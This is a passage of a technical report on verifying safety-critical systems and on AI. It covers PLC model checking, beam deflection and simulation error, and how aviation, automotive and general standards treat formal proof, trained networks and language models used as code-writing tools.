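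More than half of the assertions, 86 of 167, also failed on the original circuit. Many of the failed assertions correctly stated a documented requirement that OpenTitan doesn't meet. For example, its documentation describes disabling a channel of the pattern generator as equivalent to a reset, but a channel disabled in the middle of a pattern stays active. A team designing a new chip has no correct original to compare with, so an engineer would have to decide whether each failure comes from an error in the circuit, the assertion or the documentation.

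Assertions can also protect a finished circuit from later changes. *Will AI mess my RTL?*, a 2026 paper on AI-written circuit code, describes a tool that saves assertions proved on the existing version. If one fails after an AI model edits the circuit, the edit has changed the circuit's behaviour.

### Model-checking a control program

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that runs machines such as conveyors, presses and pumps. It repeats a scan cycle, in which it reads all its inputs, runs its program once from top to bottom and then updates its outputs. A program for a motor behind a safety guard might contain two lines:

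```
running := (start OR running) AND guard_closed;
motor   := running;
```

The motor starts when someone presses the button and keeps running until the guard opens. To check this, a model checker treats each scan as one step. The state is the set of values the program keeps between scans, here only "running". At every step, the checker lets the button and the guard take any value, so it covers every order in which an operator could use them. Two states and four combinations of inputs give eight cases. The motor is off in every case where the guard is open, so the property always holds.

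Swapping the two lines breaks it. In one scan, the guard is closed and someone presses start, so "running" becomes true. In the next scan, the guard is open, but the program sets the motor from the old value of "running" before updating it, so the motor is on for one scan with the guard open. The checker would print these two scans, but a test that sampled the motor a second later would pass.

AI-written programs contain errors of this kind. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared generated programs with reference programs after every scan on 301 tasks. Across eight models and four ways of generating code, 84% of the programs compiled and 72% matched the reference after every scan. In a sample of 157 failures, checking only every fifth scan would have missed 34, and checking only the last scan would have missed 98. In one case, GPT-4o assigned the bits of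 a four-bit register in the wrong order, so a new bit overwrote all four, and a reset two scans later hid the error.

In real programs, a single 16-bit number multiplies the number of states by 65,536, and a ten-second timer with a scan every 10 milliseconds multiplies it by about 1,000.

### Pipelines that generate and verify control programs

*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four pipelines, each run with seven language models, on 117 tasks. It used a separate model checker to grade the finished programs on properties that the pipelines had not been given.

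| Pipeline | Feedback while writing the program | Average pass rate | With GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | Compiler, model checker and a user | 30.2% | 44.4% |
| AutoPLC | Compiler | 62.4% | 79.5% |
| Agents4PLC | Model checker | 63.9% | 78.6% |
| SemaPLC | Compiler, requirement checklist and test runs | 72.6% | 82.1% |

SemaPLC was also faster than Agents4PLC, taking 71 seconds per task instead of 454, largely because it doesn't wait for a model checker. It discards all earlier check results whenever the model edits the program, so a late change can't be accepted based on outdated results.

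To pass in this table, a program needs to satisfy only 80% of its properties. Tasks have about five properties each, so a program could typically violate one and still pass, even if that one concerned the emergency stop. Properties that the checker couldn't settle counted as failures, so some of the failed programs may be correct. In a separate analysis of programs that SemaPLC had produced, the checker settled none of the 174 properties of programs with timers, mostly because it couldn't translate them. This is a serious gap for industrial control, where many safety functions depend on timing.

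Tu and colleagues had to revise 53 of the 117 tasks because of errors in the properties, such as wrong constants, contradictions and properties that were always true. Earlier pass rates on these tasks are therefore hard to interpret.

### When the machine doesn't respond as expected

A control program can satisfy every property about its own variables and still fail in the factory. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper closes too slowly, the lift rises without the workpiece. The paper's benchmark connects each program to a simulated plant, which moves in response to the program's outputs and supplies its next inputs.

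GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy tasks, which involve a single function, but only 25% of the hard tasks, in which separate jobs share equipment. In the hard tasks that involve positioning machinery, 65% of the runs broke a safety rule. Kim and colleagues adapted the four pipelines in the table to their benchmark and found no consistent improvement over GPT-5.5 on its own. Newer models may well do better, but PLCWorld shows that passing a pipeline's checks is poor evidence that the plant will work.

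One program from Agents4PLC satisfied all the properties that the pipeline had generated for it but then got stuck. The program was supposed to place a workpiece on a receiver, whose sensor confirms that the piece has arrived. It waited for this confirmation before opening the gripper, but the receiver couldn't confirm arrival until the gripper had released the piece. The generated properties contained the same mistake. A model checker could have found the deadlock if it had also been given a model of the receiver and a property requiring that the workpiece eventually arrive.

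PLCWorld's simulated plant includes the time devices take to respond but not contact forces or bending, so a real arm could sag under its load and miss the receiver even when the simulation succeeds.

### A beam that passes and then fails

Engineers design digital circuits so that every signal settles at 0 or 1, which makes a logical model nearly exact. Models of metal parts are less exact because the metal's stiffness varies from batch to batch, the loads are uncertain, and a part can fail in ways that the model's equations don't describe. Engineers therefore rarely prove that a physical part is safe. Instead, they simulate the part, add a safety margin and test samples.

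Consider an aluminium bar that sticks out 1 m from a wall, with a load at its free end. The bar is 50 mm square, and the end must not drop by more than 10 mm. For a load F, length L, side b and stiffness E, the standard formula for a bar with a square section is:

deflection = 4FL³ / (Eb⁴)

With F = 1,000 N, L = 1 m, b = 0.05 m and E = 70 GPa, the end drops 9.1 mm, so the design passes. If the load is uncertain by 10%, it could be as high as 1,100 N. The end would then drop 10.1 mm, and the design would fail.

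Interval analysis extends this to several uncertainties at once. Suppose the stiffness can also vary by 3% and the side by 0.5 mm. The deflection increases with load and decreases with stiffness and side length, so it is greatest, at 10.8 mm, with the heaviest load, the least stiff metal and the thinnest bar. A 51 mm bar would bend by at most 9.96 mm. The calculation proves these limits for every combination of values in the stated ranges, but accounts only for the effects included in the formula.

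| Left out of the formula | What it can do |
|---|---|
| The bar's own weight | Bends the bar another 0.2 mm, which takes the 51 mm version to 10.2 mm |
| The joint | If the fixed end tilts by a tenth of a degree, the free end drops another 1.7 mm |
| Sudden loading | A load applied all at once briefly bends the bar about twice as far |
| Fatigue | Repeated loads can start a crack at a stress that would be harmless once |
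| Manufacturing defects | A pore, scratch or poor weld concentrates stress and gives cracks a place to start |
| Heat and corrosion | Heat makes aluminium less stiff, and corrosion makes the bar thinner |

Engineers can add the first three to the model fairly easily. The others depend on the particular piece of metal and how people use it, so much of the evidence has to come from inspection and physical tests.

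### Errors in the simulation itself

Most parts have no simple formula. Finite element analysis divides such a part into small pieces, assumes a simple pattern of bending in each piece and solves the resulting equations. The pattern is an approximation, so the answer depends on the number of pieces.

The bar shows how this can mislead. Suppose the simulation treats each piece as bending into an arc of constant curvature. With n equal pieces, the computed deflection is too small by a fraction 1/(4n²). For the 50 mm bar under 1,100 N, one piece gives 7.5 mm, two give 9.4 mm and four give 9.9 mm, all of which pass. Ten pieces give 10.03 mm, which correctly fails. The error is dangerous because the simulated bar is stiffer than the real one, so a bar that bends too much can pass.

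A guaranteed error bound would prevent this mistake. With four pieces, the engineer would know that the true value lies between 9.90 and 10.06 mm. The limit falls inside that range, so the engineer would need to use more pieces to settle the question. For more complicated parts, engineers can sometimes get such a range from a second calculation that makes the part too flexible. The true answer then lies between the two results. This works best for parts that bend slightly and spring back. The range covers only the error in solving the equations, not the effects in the table above.

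### Generative design tools

A generative design tool proposes many shapes, simulates each one and keeps those that meet the constraints with the least material or cost. It tends to use up any margin that the constraints don't protect. If the only constraint on the bar were that it bend no more than 10 mm under a 1,000 N load, a tool minimising weight would reduce the side to 48.9 mm. This would save about 4% of the metal, but a load 1% heavier than planned would bend the bar past the limit. The constraints therefore have to account for uncertainties before the search starts.

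Software can check much of the physics of chip layout because engineers have reduced it to rules. Wires must have certain widths and spacings, and signals must arrive before the next clock tick on slow, typical and fast chips. Xiong and colleagues report that 95% to 100% of their Lean-based circuits that passed simulation also completed layout and passed the geometry and wiring checks. In one example with a tight clock, though, signals arrived 0.37 nanoseconds too late, and they were still that late after the model optimised the circuit for area alone. When the model received feedback on timing, they arrived 0.35 nanoseconds early.

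There is less evidence about mechanical and structural parts. BuildArena, a 2025 benchmark that Kim and colleagues cite, tests language models on construction tasks under physical constraints. Passing such a test shows that a structure works under the simulator's physics. This is useful for comparing models but far from enough to approve a bridge or an aircraft bracket.

### A formal model around the design

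Engineers can prove that a system will meet its requirements if every part meets its own, even without a proof about each part. Suppose a camera must stay within 15 mm of its intended position, and its mount consists of an arm that may bend 10 mm, a bracket that may bend 4 mm and a joint that may shift 2 mm. These add up to 16 mm, so the camera could move too far even if all three parts stay within their limits. A solver finds this conflict immediately if the limits are in a formal model of the system.

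Rakow, in *AI-Based Engineering*, proposes using AI to help build this kind of model. A generative model would suggest scenarios, rules, goals and hidden assumptions. Engineers would turn these into formal descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and tools would check the descriptions for contradictions and for situations that can never arise. The people affected would then see the results played out and correct them. Rakow presents this as a vision and gives no measurements.

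*Workflow-Level Design Principles for Trustworthy GenAI* (2026), from researchers at the University of Oldenburg and the car supplier Denso, applies a related idea to vehicles. Its pipeline finds changes in the requirements, updates the vehicle's architecture model in the modelling language SysML v2 and then repeats the tests. The researchers found that the AI missed critical changes when given the whole job in one large prompt, so they split the job into small tasks whose inputs and outputs engineers can check. *Applied Model Based Co Development for Zero Emission Flight Systems* describes a similar project for aircraft, in which a chatbot drafts the system models and formal verification checks them.

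In the camera example, if the arm's limit is reduced to 9 mm, a solver can prove that the three limits together meet the overall requirement. Simulation and physical tests are still needed to check whether an AI-designed arm stays within 9 mm.

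## What safety standards ask of learned components

None of the main safety texts on learned components requires a formal proof. Some let a proof count towards approval, and others only list formal methods among the options. Proof would be most valuable at the highest integrity levels, but the European aviation regulator currently won't approve learned components at those levels.

### How aviation gives credit for proof

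Approval under DO-178C normally depends on reviews and tests. In 2011 RTCA, the US body that publishes the standard, issued DO-333, a formal methods supplement that lets developers replace some of those reviews and tests with proof. If they prove that a function meets its detailed requirements for every input, they don't have to test it against those requirements. They must write the requirements in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, show that the method of analysis is sound, and justify each assumption. They still have to run some tests on the real processor.

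DO-333 doesn't oblige anyone to prove anything. An applicant who prefers testing can rely on it at every level, including level A.

To get the credit under DO-333, engineers must also show that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing the requirements don't call for. This replaces the usual measurement of how much code the tests exercised, since a proof doesn't run the code. The elevator contract would pass because it fixes the result for every permitted angle and change. The condition is a problem for AI components such as pedestrian detectors, for which nobody can write such a contract.

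### Why tracing and coverage break down

The code for one layer of a ReLU network is very short:

```
for each neuron:
    sum = bias[neuron]
    for each input:
        sum = sum + weight[neuron][input] * value[input]
    if (sum > 0) output[neuron] = sum
    else         output[neuron] = 0
```

An engineer can trace every line of a neural network's code to a requirement such as "compute the layer's outputs". But the same code could run a steering controller or a pedestrian detector, because the network's behavior depends on its weights. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) points out that engineers can't map these weights to requirements, which breaks the two-way link that certification relies on.

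Coverage fails too. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a network. The steering network from the section on closed loops shows how. It should compute u = −3x, where x is the car's distance to the right of the lane's centre, and it does so as 3·ReLU(−x) − 3·ReLU(x). Suppose training gets one sign wrong, so that the network computes:

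u = −3·ReLU(−x) − 3·ReLU(x)

With the car 1 m to the right, u is −3 m/s, which is correct. This one test runs every line above and takes both branches, because one neuron's sum is positive and the other's is negative. It also meets the strictest coverage measure in DO-178C, the one for level A. But with the car 1 m to the left, u is still −3 m/s, and the car drives out of its lane.

A verifier would find this fault at once if an engineer gave it the property "steer towards the centre" to check, so the obstacle to certification is mostly the missing requirement. When a network replaces a known calculation, engineers can take the requirement from that calculation, but they have no such source for a camera network.

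### EASA's proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains general specifications on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). These levels describe the human's role and are separate from the A to E grades for the severity of a failure.

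According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses by September. EASA had also yet to publish a second proposal, which will adapt the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for this work cover rules on aircrew, air traffic control and aerodromes, among others.

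EASA (2026) summarised the evidence it expects under "AI assurance" in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. The list includes requirements, verification and validation, robustness testing, performance monitoring, and controls on data and software versions. Formal proof is not on the list, although a proof could count as verification.

EASA sets out more detailed objectives in a series of concept papers, which guide applicants until the rules are ready. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, report that EASA is exploring formal methods, in-flight monitors and automatically generated test data as acceptable means of compliance. An acceptable means of compliance is a method the regulator has agreed to accept for meeting an objective.

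The concept papers also limit where developers can use AI. EASA will initially accept only networks trained on labelled examples before use, and none in level A or B parts. A network doesn't get a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system. EASA would not accept a neural network in a level A flight control today, even with a perfect proof, although it intends to revisit the limits as assurance methods improve.

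In June, EASA (2026) released its latest concept paper for comment. It extends the scope to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and "advanced automation" (Level 3), in which the human may be remote or absent.

### Which objectives a proof can serve

In the ForMuLA project, EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could help meet the concept papers' objectives. They concluded in an April 2023 report that formal methods can assess a network's stability and robustness, and whether it behaves as intended.

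They tried this on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Stability might mean that a slight change in a vibration reading changes the estimate by only a few hours, and intended behaviour might mean that the estimate never rises when the vibration gets worse. An engineer can write both properties as inequalities, much like those for ACAS Xu.

The bearing network is a favourable case. It takes sensor readings, and a wrong estimate has less immediate consequences than a wrong steering command because maintenance staff use the output on the ground. EASA and Collins also found that the tools needed further development to handle large inputs. The tools have since improved, and α,β-CROWN settled every problem about networks of this kind at the 2026 competition.

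Cofer (2023) describes a case closer to flight control. Marabou confirmed some properties of a Boeing collision-avoidance network and exposed unintended behaviour. The demonstration system included a backup planner and a run-time monitor to choose between the two plans, and the engineers tested it with a deliberately defective network.

A proof doesn't help much with generalisation, which is how well a network performs on data it hasn't seen. EASA's objective LM-04 asks for a numerical bound on this. One simple bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. If a network gets a fraction e of n independent test examples wrong, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate is at most:

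e + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

If a network makes errors on 1% of 100,000 test examples, the upper bound on its true error rate is about 1.39% at 95% confidence. This bound assumes that the test examples come from the same conditions as real use. A verifier can't prove that assumption, because it concerns the aircraft's operating conditions, not the network. Applicants therefore need representative data to show that a network generalises, however good proof tools become.

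### Defining the conditions a proof covers

A proof for certification also needs an exact description of the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work. Liu explains in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace* that engineers commonly let each input vary independently within its range in the training data. This allows combinations of inputs that can't happen, and a counterexample that relies on one is no use to a certifier.

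Suppose a network receives the aircraft's altitude and the outside air pressure. The data run from sea level, where the pressure is about 1,013 hectopascals, to 40,000 feet, where it is about 188. If the range of each input were specified separately, the ranges would allow sea-level pressure at 40,000 feet. A network could fail on that combination without endangering a real aircraft, because no aircraft would encounter it.

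Liu proposes replacing independent ranges with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the data. At 20,000 feet, where the pressure in a standard atmosphere is about 466 hectopascals, independent ranges allow anything from 188 to 1,013, while the convex hull allows only about 466 to 600. The hull has flat sides, so it can be written as linear constraints, which the leading verifiers can use directly.

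The convex hull still includes some impossible combinations of inputs, and it leaves out real conditions missing from the data, such as unusual weather. The aircraft therefore needs to check that its current inputs lie within the region covered by the proof, and to respond safely when they don't.

### The joint industry standard

US and European regulators accept DO-178C, and the aviation industry wants a comparable standard for machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have worked on one since 2019 under the names ARP6983 and ED-324, but it has taken longer than they planned. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives a publication target of June 2026 and mentions about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's page, still listed the standard as a draft in late October,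 with a new target of 31 December 2026.

The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before release and don't change afterwards. Developers can't use the standard for functions that the hazard analysis puts above level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee couldn't agree on guidance for levels A and B. EUROCAE plans supporting documents for mid-2027, including one on reinforcement learning.

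The draft standard splits development into two stages. Engineers first train the model and verify it on their own computers. They then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and have to show that it still performs as it did. Because rounding can differ between the two machines, a proof about the trained model needs further evidence before it supports a claim about the implemented one.

The draft covers formal methods, and EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) announces a video in which Cofer discusses their use. In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov expects them to play a large role in approving machine learning on aircraft. Cofer and Kirov both work for Collins, which has invested heavily in these methods, so other companies may be less keen on them. Because the highest levels are excluded, a company may also find that thorough testing is enough and costs less.

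### The FAA's case-by-case route

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. The first notable one was a network from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The pilot makes the decision, so the function is only level D. The FAA and Collins agreed on the evidence and recorded it in an approved "issue paper", the document the FAA uses for questions that its existing guidance doesn't settle. The evidence covered the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results.

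The altitude network also replaced a slower conventional algorithm. This makes it an easier case than a vision network, because engineers can compare its answers with those of the algorithm.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the joint standard concentrates too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for characteristics such as expected error, confidence and sensitivity, and to show that the deployed system meets them. Sensitivity, the amount by which the output changes when an input changes slightly, is well suited to proof. In the earlier example y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), raising x₁ by 0.1 can raise y by at most 0.2, and a verifier can prove this for every input. Tests in the region where both ReLUs are off would show no change in y.

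The FAA report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) reviews verification and validation methods, including run-time assurance. It calls for more research and for new AI-specific standards and certification processes. The project ran from September 2021 to September 2024, so it predates many of the results described in earlier sections. The report is research and sets no requirements for applicants.

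### An argument for a level A network

Another FAA-sponsored study, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), examines what approval at the highest level could involve. The researchers invented a system that keeps an aircraft in the middle of the runway after landing. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway, and neural networks estimate the aircraft's angle and its distance from the centre line. The flight management system then steers the aircraft.

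The safety argument has to establish three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to the usual objectives:

| Property | What engineers have to show |
|---|---|
| Intent | The behaviour they specified is the behaviour people want |
| Correctness | The product behaves as specified in all foreseeable conditions |
| Innocuity | Anything in the product beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm |

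For ordinary code, tracing helps with innocuity because it exposes lines that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues accept that engineers can't always trace parts of a network to requirements. Instead, they list every way the network could contribute to a hazard, and require either the component or the system that uses its output to deal with each one. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if all three position estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

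This argument depends on the list of failures being complete, which Paul and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove mathematically. The example requirement also would not catch a mistake that all three networks make, because their outputs would agree. If repainted runway markings caused the same error in all three, the system would steer the aircraft off the centre line without raising an alert.

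Paul and colleagues don't prescribe any tool or method for supporting the argument, so either a robustness proof or tests could support the correctness claim. They show a possible structure for a level A case but give no evidence that a real network could satisfy it. Their work isn't FAA policy.

### Cars and general industry

ISO 26262 recommends formal verification for software units at ASIL C and D, but only as one of several methods. Car makers who use AI can also turn to ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, which adapts ISO 26262 to AI, along with ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any malfunction. This partly answers Van Eikema Hommes's objection that systems can do what their designers intended and still be dangerous. The manufacturer has to build an argument from evidence about the data, the training, the tests and the vehicle's behaviour in use. That evidence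 can include a proof, but ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't require one.

Under UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, developers write a safety case, in which evidence and reasoning support each claim about the product's safety. For the claim "the car can always stop before an obstacle", the evidence might include a proof about the braking monitor, measurements of the brakes and tests of the distance sensor. The proof would have no special status, and an assessor would still have to check whether its assumptions about the sensor are true.

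For industry in general, ISO and its sister organisation, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), published a technical report on AI and functional safety in 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469. It divides AI technology into three classes:

| Class | Can engineers show that it is safe enough? |
|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing safety standards |
| II | Yes, if they add suitable methods to those standards |
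| III | No, because no known set of methods is sufficient |

ISO/IEC TS 22440 develops this report into a specification. Formal verification is one method that could help with class II. A small collision-avoidance network would probably belong in class II, since engineers can state and prove useful properties of it. A large vision network might fall into class III if it carried out a safety function alone, and into a lower class if a simple monitor could override it.

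### Proof as one option among several

ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 covers the verification and validation of all kinds of AI systems. The draft that ISO/IEC (2025) put to a vote in July 2025 lets an organisation use formal methods, simulation, evaluation or any combination of them. Evaluation here includes statistical analysis and benchmarks, so a developer could follow the specification without a formal proof. The draft went back to the committee that October. A revised version reached the approval stage in February 2026, and ISO/IEC (2026) was still selling it as a final draft in August.

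The 2025 draft also recommends strengthening the precondition, the postcondition or both when a solver can't settle whether a network has a property. Strengthening the precondition makes the proof easier only by reducing the inputs it covers. An engineer who does this for a pedestrian detector might exclude the dim images that caused the difficulty. The overly narrow elevator precondition has the same weakness. An assessor should compare the final precondition with the full operational design domain.

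One published standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), deals specifically with proofs about neural networks. It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness. It is useful to a company that has already decided to use proof, because it gives the company and its assessor a shared method. A draft of a companion standard on statistical methods for assessing robustness, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), became available in February 2026.

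### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats many AI safety components as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The Act suggests using backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this resilience. Where relevant, providers must protect the system against tampering with its training data and against inputs designed to make it fail.

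Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds and doesn't mention formal proof. A proof of local robustness would be good evidence of protection against small changes to an image, but much weaker evidence of accuracy.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to aircraft and cars. Instead, the Act amends the laws for those sectors to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts new rules under them. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore meet the Act's requirements through aviation rules that EASA hasn't finished.

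The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases. The original text set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those in regulated products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so it is risky to plan a product around the original dates.

### Whether large vision networks must rely on testing

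The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives two reasons why formal verification doesn't work for large perception networks. Nobody knows how to specify something like "there is a car in this image", and proofs of robustness cover only narrow kinds of change and don't scale to large, deep networks. It concludes that verification "is forced to rely on testing".

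The claim about scale needs some qualification, because size alone no longer rules out a proof. The 2026 competition results described earlier include proofs about a very large image network. However, some of the properties were extremely narrow, and many problems about much smaller vision transformers remained unsolved. A useful proof about a full-size camera network is not yet possible.

The claim about specification has held up better. The competition's benchmark with an image generator comes closer to a meaningful requirement, but engineers can check the generator's pictures only by comparing them with real images. Testing is therefore still necessary, though in a different part of the argument.

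The National Academies also note that restricting a system to its operational design domain is difficult. A car approved only for clear weather has to recognise fog, and if it uses a trained vision network to do so, it will sometimes be wrong. Any proof that assumes clear weather then does not apply when it is needed. New kinds of vehicle cause similar problems, because a network may represent an unfamiliar object in the same way as a familiar one and so fail to distinguish them.

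Testing also has serious limits. The National Academies describe a network that learned to tell bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Testing it on more photographs of bears in snow would only have made it look better. Testers would find the fault only if they thought to try a bear on grass or a dog in snow. The National Academies also report that the best networks on a well-known robustness benchmark classify little more than 70% of images correctly under attack. That figure comes from particular attacks, so a stronger one could lower it.

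For a large vision network, a credible safety case today therefore has to combine extensive testing with a safeguard that doesn't use the same network, such as the lidar monitor described earlier. Proof has a clear role in that safeguard and in small networks with physical inputs. The current texts allow this division of work but leave the manufacturer to choose it:

| Text | Status | Scope | Place of formal proof |
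|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Published 2011 | Airborne software, with no special provision for trained networks | Credited in place of some reviews and tests |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, comments closed March 2026 | Level 1 and 2 AI in aviation | Not required; EASA is exploring it as a means of compliance |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Offline supervised learning, up to level C | Covered in the draft as a possible method |
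| FAA research reports | Published June and July 2026, not policy | Machine learning on aircraft | One possible form of evidence |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | AI in road vehicles | Optional evidence |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Autonomous products | Optional evidence in a safety case |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Follows a 2024 technical report | AI and functional safety in general | A possible additional method |
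| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Final draft, 2026 | AI systems in general | One of three approaches to choose from |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published 2023 | Robustness of neural networks | Guidance for those who choose it |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | In force since 2024, applied in phases | High-risk AI, with separate rules for aircraft and cars | Not mentioned |

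## What safety standards ask of AI used as a design tool

When AI writes a product's code instead of running inside the product, the rules for development tools such as compilers, code generators and test tools apply. Because these tools can make mistakes, the standards let engineers either verify a tool's output as thoroughly as if a person had written it or qualify the tool, which means collecting evidence that it is reliable enough for them to skip some of those checks.

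Aircraft developers seldom qualify their compilers because they test the compiled program on the real processor anyway. DO-178C has no rule against leaving a language model unqualified for the same reason. A team that did this would still have to do all the work of checking the code, though it would no longer have to write it.

### How aviation grades a tool

DO-330, which RTCA published alongside DO-178C in 2011, explains how to qualify a tool. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) accepts it as one way to comply with European rules. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the principle from DO-178C that the tool must give at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

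A tool needs qualification only if engineers use it to skip, shorten or automate a step of DO-178C without verifying its output. The required tool qualification level (TQL) then depends on what the tool does and on the level of the software. TQL-1 is the strictest.

| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: produces part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
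| Criterion 2: automates a check, and engineers use the result to skip other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: automates a check, and engineers skip only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215* how the two kinds of checking tool differ. DO-178C relies on successive filters to catch errors, and a tool needs more evidence if its use removes one of the later filters. Suppose a proof tool shows that no addition in a program can overflow. Criterion 3 applies if engineers only stop looking for overflows in code review, but criterion 2 applies if they also drop the overflow tests.

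The work required varies greatly between levels. At TQL-5, a team can qualify a tool without data from its developer. The team writes down what it needs the tool to do, tests the tool on its own computers and considers the tool's known bugs. TQL-4 also requires a description of all the tool's functions, some detail about its architecture and evidence that it works as described. At TQL-1, the effort is similar to that of developing the airborne software itself.

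Suppose an AI model writes the elevator function described in the section on generated code, and the hazard analysis puts that function at level A because a wrong elevator command could destroy the aircraft. If engineers review and test the generated code in full, the model needs no qualification. If they want to skip some of that work because they trust the model, criterion 1 applies, since the code will fly on the aircraft. At level A, criterion 1 requires qualification to TQL-1, the highest level.

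### How the car standard grades a tool

Part 8 of ISO 26262 focuses more on what happens after a tool makes an error. According to the chip maker Renesas, engineers assign a tool confidence level (TCL) based on the tool's impact (TI) and the chance of detecting its errors (TD), and the TCL determines how they must qualify the tool.

A tool gets TI1 if it can neither introduce an error into the product nor miss one, and TI2 otherwise. TD1 means high confidence that the development process will prevent or catch the tool's errors, TD2 means medium confidence, and TD3 covers everything else. Any tool with TI1 gets TCL1, which requires no qualification. For a tool with TI2, TD1 gives TCL1, TD2 gives TCL2, and TD3 gives TCL3.

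Suppose an AI model writes the function that calculates a car's stopping distance for the braking monitor described earlier, and the function is ASIL D. The model can introduce errors, so it gets TI2. To find the detection grade, engineers list the possible errors and what would catch each one:

| Possible error | What would catch it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The code multiplies where it should divide | Proof against the formula in the contract | High |
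| The square of the speed is too large for its number type | Proof that the code has no run-time errors | High |
| The calculation takes too long | Timing analysis on the car's processor | High, if it covers the slowest case |
| The contract uses the wrong unit for speed | Review by someone who knows the sensor | Depends on the reviewer |

One poorly covered error is enough to worsen the grade. Without the last check, the model would get TD3 and therefore TCL3, however good the proof tool is. The list of possible errors may also be incomplete. For tools that handle training data, Validas' *Tool qualification for high risk AI applications* suggests turning each data property in ISO/PAS 8800, such as completeness or traceability, into a class of possible errors.

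For a TCL3 tool at ASIL D, ISO 26262 most strongly recommends validating the tool against its requirements or developing it under a safety standard. It less strongly recommends relying on past experience with the tool. Language models are poorly suited to both of the preferred methods.

### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Conventional code generators, which turn a precise design such as a control diagram into source code, are an example of successful qualification. Pothon explains that the tool's requirements must define every translation rule. The developers check that each rule is correct, then test whether the tool follows it. Engineers can then skip most reviews of the generated source code, but they must still check its worst-case running time and confirm that the tool processed all the input files. In one arrangement, they can also replace some repeated tests of the product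 with a single set of tests on representative designs.

A language model has no translation rules to check. If the prompt is "never command more than 25 degrees either way", the generated code might respond to a request for a larger angle by stopping the elevator at 25 degrees, keeping the previous angle or raising an alarm. All three satisfy the prompt, and no document specifies which is correct. With a conventional code generator, an engineer has already made that choice in the diagram.

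Output also varies between runs, since a model normally chooses each word partly at random. The same prompt might produce the correct elevator function on one run and the one that wraps round on the next. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but the model can still make the same mistake repeatedly, and a small change to the prompt can still lead to quite different code. Success on representative examples is therefore much weaker evidence than it is for a generator that treats every addition in the same way.

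Testing the model statistically would also be slow. As with the reactor shutdown system, the model would have to produce about 30,000 correct programs to support a failure rate of one in 10,000, and the result would apply only to similar tasks and to that version of the model.

Vendors replace their models every few months. When a tool changes, DO-330 requires an impact analysis to decide which checks to repeat. The maker of a conventional code generator can list the rules it changed, but retraining a model can alter its behaviour on any task. ISO 26262 accepts past use as evidence for trusting a tool only if the version is the same. A team could avoid updates by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would still have no specification to qualify the model against.

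### Moving the burden to the checker

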